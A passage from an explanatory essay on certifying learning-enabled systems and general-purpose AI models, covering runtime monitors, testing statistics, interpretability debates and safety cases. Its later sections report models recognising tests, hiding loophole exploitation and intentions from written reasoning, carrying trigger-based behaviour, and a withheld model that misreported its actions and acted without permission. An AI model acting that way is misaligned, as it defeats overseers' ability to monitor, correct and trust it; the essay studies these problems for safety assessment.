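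Formal verification therefore does not yet refute premise 4 for networks that interpret images. The missing specification would also limit a proof built from a network's circuits.

### A monitor and a safe fallback

A runtime monitor watches the network in operation and hands control to a safe fallback when the system crosses a limit. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) says that the learned component "may still contain surprises", but that the design around it should keep them from affecting safety.

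For aircraft, the main standard for this approach is ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions that are complex or were not developed to traditional aerospace standards. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including FAA and Boeing staff, explained the reasoning behind the revision.

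Suppose a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. The monitor measures the distance from the centreline by satellite positioning, and the fallback is a simple controller that applies the brakes. The edge of the safe area is 8 metres from the centreline. If the aircraft can drift sideways at 1.5 metres per second, and stopping it takes 2 seconds, it can move another 3 metres after the monitor reacts. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes no more than 5 metres from the centreline, which keeps the aircraft within the safe area whatever made the network drift.

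The safety case now depends mostly on evidence about the monitor, the switch and the fallback. ASTM requires these components to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. This is often feasible because they can be short conventional programs that engineers read, trace and test in the usual way.

The design assumes that a safe fallback exists, such as stopping, which an aircraft can do on a taxiway but not in the air. It also assumes that the monitor can detect the danger. Drifting off a centreline is easy to measure, but if a car's network misses a pedestrian, the monitor needs another way to detect them, such as a radar that detects obstacles without recognising them. A monitor that had to recognise people in the same camera images would face the same problem as the network.

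### When the network and the monitor fail together

Suppose a network fails dangerously once per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one failure in 10,000. If the two are independent and the fallback always works, the combined rate is:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000 per hour

Now suppose that 1% of the network's failures have a cause that also blinds the monitor, such as fog that affects both sensors. The monitor misses all of these and one in 10,000 of the others:

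1/1,000 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1/10,000) ≈ 1/100,000 per hour

The system is about 100 times more dangerous than first calculated. Making the monitor more reliable in clear weather would hardly help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause.

| Share of network failures that also blind the monitor | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 5 million |
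| 0.1% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |

Testing alone is a slow way to show that the monitor misses only a small share of the network's failures. To show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than one in 10,000 of the failures that actually occur, engineers would need to see it catch about 30,000 in a row. If the network fails once per 1,000 hours, that takes 30 million hours. Testing the whole system directly for a rate of one failure per 10 million hours would take just as long, so adding a monitor saves no testing unless engineers have some other reason to believe the two fail independently. They could provoke failures on purpose, but the failures they know how to provoke may not be the ones that occur in service.

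The other reason can come from the design. The taxiing monitor uses satellite signals and the network uses a camera, so glare on the lens cannot make both fail. Engineers can check other possible shared causes of failure, such as power supplies, maps and weather, in the same way without knowing how the network computes its outputs, but they cannot be sure that their list is complete. In *ML meets aerospace*, Luettig, Akhiat and Daw doubt whether the usual rules for combining redundant components apply to machine learning, given the "lack of proof that independence can be maintained".

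They found that both networks in their own system, ADIMA, could fail on the same device. ADIMA identifies what someone has plugged into an aircraft's electronics from how the device's voltage changes with current. One network classifies the colour of an LED. The other, an autoencoder, compresses the measurements and tries to rebuild them, and a large error suggests that the device is unfamiliar. The first network classified every motor and every empty socket as an LED, usually with almost complete confidence, and the autoencoder caught these mistakes. But later measurements included a different type of green LED that behaved electrically like a blue one. The first network classified it as blue, and the autoencoder did not flag it as unfamiliar.

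An engineer could have predicted this weakness from the design, because both networks receive only the electrical measurements. A light sensor would have distinguished the colours. So an engineer can argue for independence without explaining the network, provided that the monitor uses different information.

How strong that argument must be depends on the target failure rate. At level C, where the target is roughly one failure in 100,000 hours, the certifier could accept an overlap of about 1%. At level B, where it is one in 10 million, the overlap would have to be well below 0.01%, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify that figure by going through a list of causes. An explanation of why the network fails would help, at least by suggesting shared causes that nobody had listed. EASA accepts monitoring as a way to mitigate gaps in explanation, but it does not yet allow machine learning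 at level B, even with a monitor.

### Testing from the outside

Statistical testing works for any kind of model and needs no access to the model's weights or training data, so a manufacturer can have a product tested without revealing how it works. Testers draw inputs at random from a defined population, count the failures, and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate. If n tests produce no failures, the 95% upper limit is about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that is 3 in 10,000, and three failures would raise it to about 7.8 in 10,000.

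The limit holds only for the population that the testers sampled. Suppose the landing aid misses the pad on one landing in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night. If 10% of the test landings take place at night, its expected failure rate is:

0.9 × 1/10,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 900

If half the landings in service are at night, the rate is about 1 in 200. The first figure is correct for a different mix of landings.

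Testers who record the time of day can report separate rates for day and night, and an operator can then recalculate the overall rate for any mix of the two. This is impossible for a condition the testers did not record, such as whether a windsock is in view. Writing the condition into the operational design domain does not solve the problem. Luettig and colleagues point out that a performance guarantee extends only as far as the distribution of the data behind it, which can be narrower than the domain the developer declared. The distribution can also drift after approval, even if the developer made no mistake.

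Certification bodies are nevertheless starting to accept such evidence. In October 2026 TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, announced a partnership with QuantPi, whose software tests AI systems from the outside and reports results with confidence limits. The partnership focuses initially on robots and other industrial machines. QuantPi's chief executive said that a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess products under EU law, had formally recognised the company's evidence for machinery.

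The only source for this is the companies' own statement, which doesn't report any certificate granted based on such evidence, any failure rate the tests have demonstrated, or how many tests a certifier would consider sufficient. The companies concede that it is difficult to model and test the full range of conditions in which such machines may operate. The partnership shows that a major certification body sees a place for evidence that involves no explanation, but not that this evidence is enough for a function whose failure could kill someone.

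For such a function, statistical tests refute premise 4 only if testing can demonstrate the required rate and the conditions of use stay close to those of the tests. A slow warehouse robot in a fenced area might qualify. A landing aid that its operator may use on new rooftops would qualify only if someone retested it for each new kind of site.

### Three properties instead of a list of methods

An applicant can combine proofs, monitors and tests, but needs some way to argue that together they are enough. NASA and the FAA have supported work on a framework for this called the Overarching Properties. Under it, the applicant has to show three things, by any means the certifier will accept. Luettig and colleagues, of the University of Stuttgart, tried it on ADIMA. One use they considered was emergency lighting, at assurance level A.

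| Property | What the applicant must show | Some of the evidence for ADIMA | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The written description of the system's behaviour is correct and complete | Operating limits, data requirements and required accuracy | Whether the list of operating conditions is complete and the data represent it |
| Correctness | The system behaves as described in foreseeable conditions | Tests on aircraft hardware with real measurements | How much test data is enough |
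| Innocuity | Anything the description does not call for has no unacceptable effect | Tests with added noise, analysis of the network's sensitivity and a study of outliers | Whether the list of possible unintended behaviours is complete |

Innocuity is close to premise 1 of the certification argument, since both concern unacceptable unintended behaviour. Engineers cannot pick out extraneous parts of a network as they can with conventional code, so Luettig and colleagues listed general ways in which a network might misbehave, such as reacting badly to noise or unfamiliar data, and looked for evidence against each. Their evidence includes a sensitivity analysis that uses explanation methods, but the framework itself does not require explanations.

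The trial also shows that a safety case can follow a sound framework and still fall far short of sufficient. The desired error rate was at most one in a million. The network made no errors on its validation data, but this contained only 320 curves, a fifth of the 1,600 total. Even if all 320 were independent, a perfect score would be consistent with a true error rate of almost 1%. The curves came from just 80 LEDs, and because they were split randomly, measurements of the same LED probably appeared in both the training and the validation data.

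Formal verification might fill part of that gap, because ADIMA's inputs are voltages rather than pixels. Engineers could specify the range of voltages that a motor produces at each current and use a solver to check whether the autoencoder would accept any curve within that range. A proof that it would accept none would cover every such motor without requiring an explanation of either network, but it would not cover devices the engineers had not considered.

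## Explaining general-purpose AI models

Nobody can list everything that people will ask a general-purpose AI model to do, whereas engineers can list many of the devices that someone might plug into ADIMA. The best-known general-purpose models are large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment, then train further to follow instructions. An agent is a model connected to tools, so it can search the web, run programs or send messages over many steps without a person approving each one.

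Suppose an air-taxi company has an AI agent keep its maintenance records. The agent reads mechanics' notes, orders parts and moves aircraft in and out of service. The company can write a specification for this job and test the agent on old records. The model's developer has a harder problem, because other customers use the same model to write code or ask about their symptoms. The model's operational design domain is more or less anything that someone can type, and no set of tests can represent that. The model also has no complete specification. "Follow instructions unless that would cause harm" is a sensible aim, but nobody can define harm in terms of word fragments, just as nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

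A certifier could therefore assess the job the model is used for instead of the model itself. A short conventional program could block any aircraft from returning to service without a mechanic's signed inspection, whatever the agent writes. Like the automatic brakes on the taxiway, this safeguard requires no explanation of the network. But it doesn't help the developer decide whether to release the model, since many customers won't build such a safeguard. Most of the debate about explaining general-purpose models concerns that decision.

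### Tests that a model can recognise

A language model can detect signs that a situation is staged, such as a password left in an implausibly convenient place. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It undermines a test if the model behaves better whenever it detects that it is being tested.

Suppose the maintenance agent recognises a share r of its tests and never falsifies a record in those. Only the remaining tests tell us anything about its behaviour in service. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is then not 3/n but:

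3 / (n(1 − r))

The table gives the limit after 3,000 clean tests.

| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| 90% | 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 99% | 30 | 1 in 10 |
| All | 0 | No limit |

Testers rarely know r. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers can count how often that text mentions a test. But the count is only a rough guide, because a model might detect a test without mentioning it, or mention one without behaving any differently.

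In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported on training meant to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's model o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' reasoning often referred to being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions became rarer if it mentioned a test and more common if it did not. So some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

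Anthropic reported around the same time that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from its automated audits. Its researchers also tried to suppress the awareness inside the model, using a technique called steering. Let h be the activity of one layer, and let v be the average difference in that activity between obvious tests and ordinary requests. Steering replaces h with:

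h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. If misbehaviour becomes more common under steering, as it did in some of Anthropic's tests, the original test results were too optimistic. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, cited this work in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) as a case in which simple steering worked better than complex methods.

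Steering gives a certifier useful evidence without an explanation of how the model detects a test. But the evidence is inconclusive if steering doesn't change the model's behaviour. The model may behave well whether or not it is being tested, or the steering vector may have missed whatever the model uses to recognise tests.

### Testing the developer's understanding

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, proposed in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023) that evaluators should also examine how well a developer understands its model. His main concern is alignment, meaning that a model's aims match what its developers intend. A capable model with other aims might deceive evaluators in every test. Checking for deception would then mean outwitting the model, which could be harder than training one that isn't deceptive. If regulators relied on behavioural tests alone, passing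 them would come to count as being safe, and developers would have little reason to do more.

He is less worried about tests of ability than about tests of aims, a distinction that *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) discusses. A developer who suspects that a model is hiding a skill can train it further on tasks that need the skill. Because that training rewards success, the model would have trouble continuing to underperform. Developers can't use training in a comparable way to expose hidden aims, because a model that only pretends to share their aims can score as well as one that really shares them.

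Under Hubinger's proposal, the developer would have to show that it knows what sort of model it has produced and why training produced it. The developer would have to show more understanding for more capable models. The standard should not prescribe any one method, including mechanistic interpretability, but it must demand enough understanding to catch dangerous failures. Behavioural tests would continue alongside this requirement.

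Hubinger admits that nobody knows how to prove that they understand a model. The table lists the methods proposed in his post and, in the last two rows, in the discussion below it.

| Test | What the developer would show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal scrubbing | Scrambling the parts of the network that the explanation calls irrelevant doesn't change the behaviour | "The whole network is relevant" always passes |
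| Auditing game | The developer's tools can find differences and faults across many models | It grades the tools, not the understanding of this model |
| Prediction | The developer can forecast how the model will behave on new tasks | Training a similar model and watching it might do as well |
| Removing data | The developer can remove a fault by deleting training examples, without adding any | Retraining a leading model each time is too expensive |
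| Explaining past failures | The developer can give the exact cause of every failure so far | It comes too late for a failure that nobody can undo |

Prediction can also fail because a model might change its behaviour only when it receives a signal that testers cannot fake, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Correct predictions of its everyday behaviour are little evidence of what it would do then. For the same reason, Hubinger wants understanding that holds in the worst case, not just on average over a narrow set of inputs. Researchers at Redwood Research, where causal scrubbing was developed, replied that they were working on its weakness by penalising large explanations and letting an adversary look for supposedly irrelevant parts that do affect the output.

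An auditing game is essentially the planted-fault test suggested earlier for the landing aid, and it is the only test in the table that would give an assessor an error rate. Explaining past failures is the easiest test to adopt, because accident investigators already work this way. But a developer who has explained every failure so far may still be unable to explain the next one, and explaining a failure doesn't prevent it.

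### Amodei's scan

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is the best-known argument for looking inside models. Amodei blames many of AI's risks on the fact that nobody understands how the models work. Developers cannot rule out deception by talking to a model, because a deceptive model's answers would be unreliable. They also have to find out by trial and error which prompts get around a model's safeguards. If they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all such prompts systematically.

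He hopes for a "brain scan" that would very probably reveal a tendency to deceive, weak safeguards and other problems. Developers would scan a model, treat the problem through training, and scan again, as doctors do with MRI. In one exercise at Anthropic, a team planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. More than one found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

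Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years. But he cautioned that researchers had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet and thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, which would mean they had found at most about 3%.

Amodei nevertheless opposed a legal requirement to scan models, at least at that stage, because it wasn't clear what such a law should require. He wanted the law to make developers disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. His position weakens the case for certification, because he is one of the strongest advocates of understanding models and did not think anyone could yet write a test for it.

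### Why Nanda doubts it

Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, no longer believes that looking inside models is the only realistic way to get highly reliable safeguards. The usual argument for interpretability is that a deceptive model could fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. Nanda thinks people who make this argument hold behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Interpretability tools introduce errors, researchers have no correct answer to compare their findings with, and failing to find deception doesn't prove that there is none.

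He tentatively sets the standard for high reliability at a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe when the systems are far more intelligent than people. He doesn't expect either approach to meet that standard without a breakthrough. He still wants developers to use interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, because it may catch what the others miss.

One reader objected that engineers who understood 99.9% of a model could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Others replied that they doubted any existing explanation covers more than 20–50% of even the tiny parts it describes. They added that the exact values of supposedly understood features could carry undeclared information. Concept bottleneck models have the same problem, known as leakage.

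Another reader cited probes, which are simple formulas that researchers train to detect a property from a model's internal activity h:

probability of deception = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Apollo Research built a probe that reportedly detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. He likes probes, though, and told the 80,000 Hours podcast that this "really boring technique" works.

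Even 99% accuracy could be too low for some purposes. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive replies and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones, and one reply in 100,000 is deceptive. In a million replies, the probe would flag nearly all of the 10 deceptive ones, along with about 10,000 honest ones, so roughly one alarm in 1,000 would be real. Such a probe could still help a developer who has a second way to check the alarms, but it would not justify a certificate, particularly since the deceptive replies it misses may not be a random sample.

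A different objection is the argument from the two landing networks, that only internal evidence can distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one with the same test results. Nanda's doubts don't refute this argument, because examining a model's internals may be necessary but not reliable enough.

The most awkward comment for certification came from a reader who largely agreed with Nanda. The reader distinguished finding deception from convincing other people that you have found it, and doubted that internal evidence alone could convince them. A certifier would be one of those people, and would have to accept or reject a model because of a pattern of numbers that only the developer's specialists can interpret.

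### A misguided quest?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, object to trying to reverse-engineer models at all. They compare a large model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. A leading model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a paragraph. They argue that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would need a model that large. A summary also leaves out the unusual cases that no simple rule gets right, which are often the dangerous ones.

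They think the field's record supports them. In 2021 researchers reported that a neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of texts. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, did one task, and the parts it identified worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. In March 2025 DeepMind researchers made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

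Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer top-down methods such as representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers using it look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken them. Hendrycks and Hiscott therefore don't oppose the use of internal evidence, but they doubt that researchers need to know the mechanism behind it.

The argument from compression is strong against a complete explanation of a language model, but weaker against a narrow claim, such as the one about the braking network and the dashboard light. Their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" also seems too harsh on the science, since the Dallas circuit described earlier correctly predicted a particular wrong answer. The verdict is more accurate about what a certifier could have used in 2025. Representation engineering doesn't solve the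 certifier's problem, because Nanda already included it in his forecast.

Nanda's own team moved partly towards the sceptics' view. By December 2025 it had given up on fully reverse-engineering models and chose work it could check on current models, using measurable tasks linked to a safety goal.

### The model's own account

A model's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, looks like the explanation that certifiers have been asking for. It is in plain English and easy to obtain. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether it accurately reflects how the model reaches its answers.

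"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models' written reasoning mentions hints that influence their answers. Each model answered a multiple-choice question, then answered it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A or a snippet of data containing the supposed answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both mentioned it less often on the harder of two sets of questions.

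Suppose a hint changes a model's answers to 200 questions, and the model's written reasoning includes the hint's influence in 25% of them, or 50 cases. In the other 150, the reader sees an argument for the answer that leaves out what changed it. Similarly, the maintenance agent might release an aircraft because the day's schedule was full but write only about the state of the brakes.

Further training that rewarded correct answers on difficult problems made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on the other. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models in six settings that each had a loophole for earning rewards without doing the task properly. The models learned to use the loophole on more than 99% of the prompts, but in five of the settings it appeared in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

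The hint experiment tests whether the text reports an influence, while the experiments on driving models described earlier tested whether the text affects the action. A model could pass either test and fail the other. The figures cover only answers that a hint had changed, and a model can pick a letter without working anything out in writing, so they don't mean that 75% of a model's reasoning is false. Nanda expects the text to be more informative on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, where the model probably has to write down intermediate steps to use them later.

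Developers mostly use a model's reasoning to catch misbehaviour, and the reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful for that. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easy to monitor, even if the rest of its reasoning poorly reflects how it reached its answer.

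That advantage may not last. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper co-written by several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. The Stack quotes the model's system card as calling this "a substantial decrease" in monitorability.

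These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. It thinks the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, which fits Nanda's expectation. It still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model besides reading its chain of thought.

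Future designs could make models' reasoning harder to read. Astra uses a looped Transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation between written words. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

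Given this evidence, a certifier can't treat a model's written reasoning as a process-level explanation. Like other doubtful explanations, it can suggest what to test, but the hint experiment shows that finding no fault in the text can be weak evidence that the model has none.

### What developers offer as evidence

Developers usually publish a system card with a major model to report what they tested and found. Most of this evidence concerns behaviour. For Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. System cards can also include evidence from a model's internals. Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to check whether the behavioural tests could be trusted, but this did not explain how the model reaches its decisions.

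Behavioural tests can be enough to stop a release. OpenAI withheld the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI did not need to know why the model behaved this way to withhold it. Evaluation awareness casts doubt only on good test results, so a bad result is still good evidence of a problem, however the model works.

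Safety cases could bring such evidence together. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. This explanation of the developer's confidence may include an account of the model's computation but doesn't have to. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares the idea with established practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case covers a given context. A general-purpose model has no single context of use, so its developer has to argue either from what the model is unable to do or from safeguards that work in every context.

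OpenAI took a step in this direction with "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not a model's later use. They ask developers to:

- clean up the training tasks and penalise models that exploit loopholes in them
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's reasoning
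- track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress
- attack their own isolated test environments to find and close gaps
- store records of what agents do where nobody can alter them
- monitor agents live, with an automatic pause when one may cause harm.

None of these requires an explanation of the model's computation. The rule about graders does protect one possible source of explanation, because a model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to write it whether or not it is faithful. The threshold for recognising tests is the most important item for a certifier because it would limit r in the formula above. But a developer who estimates r from what the model writes is relying on text that may not be faithful.

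OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November 2026, it listed them among its new processes and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. OpenAI conducts these reviews itself, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, whereas an aircraft manufacturer must convince an outside authority.

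### What the law requires before release

No law or voluntary code now in force appears to require developers to explain a general-purpose model's computation before releasing it. OpenAI (2026) lists California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as rules that its safety practices must meet. The Californian law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. Amodei had recommended similar disclosure.

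The EU code is a voluntary way to show compliance with the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, which are separate from the high-risk rules discussed earlier. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and justify why the remaining risk is acceptable. They could use interpretability in that justification but are not required to.

The industry may set stricter terms for itself. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Around the start of December 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed common limits on capability. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to show adequate safeguards before a model crossed each limit. The criteria for the first limit would centre on monitorability. Altman and Brockman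 argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand.

This comes close to Hubinger's idea of demanding more understanding as models become more capable, although a monitor that spots bad behaviour does not have to understand what caused it. OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a text of N word fragments:

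perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model assigned the i-th fragment, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and that the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.
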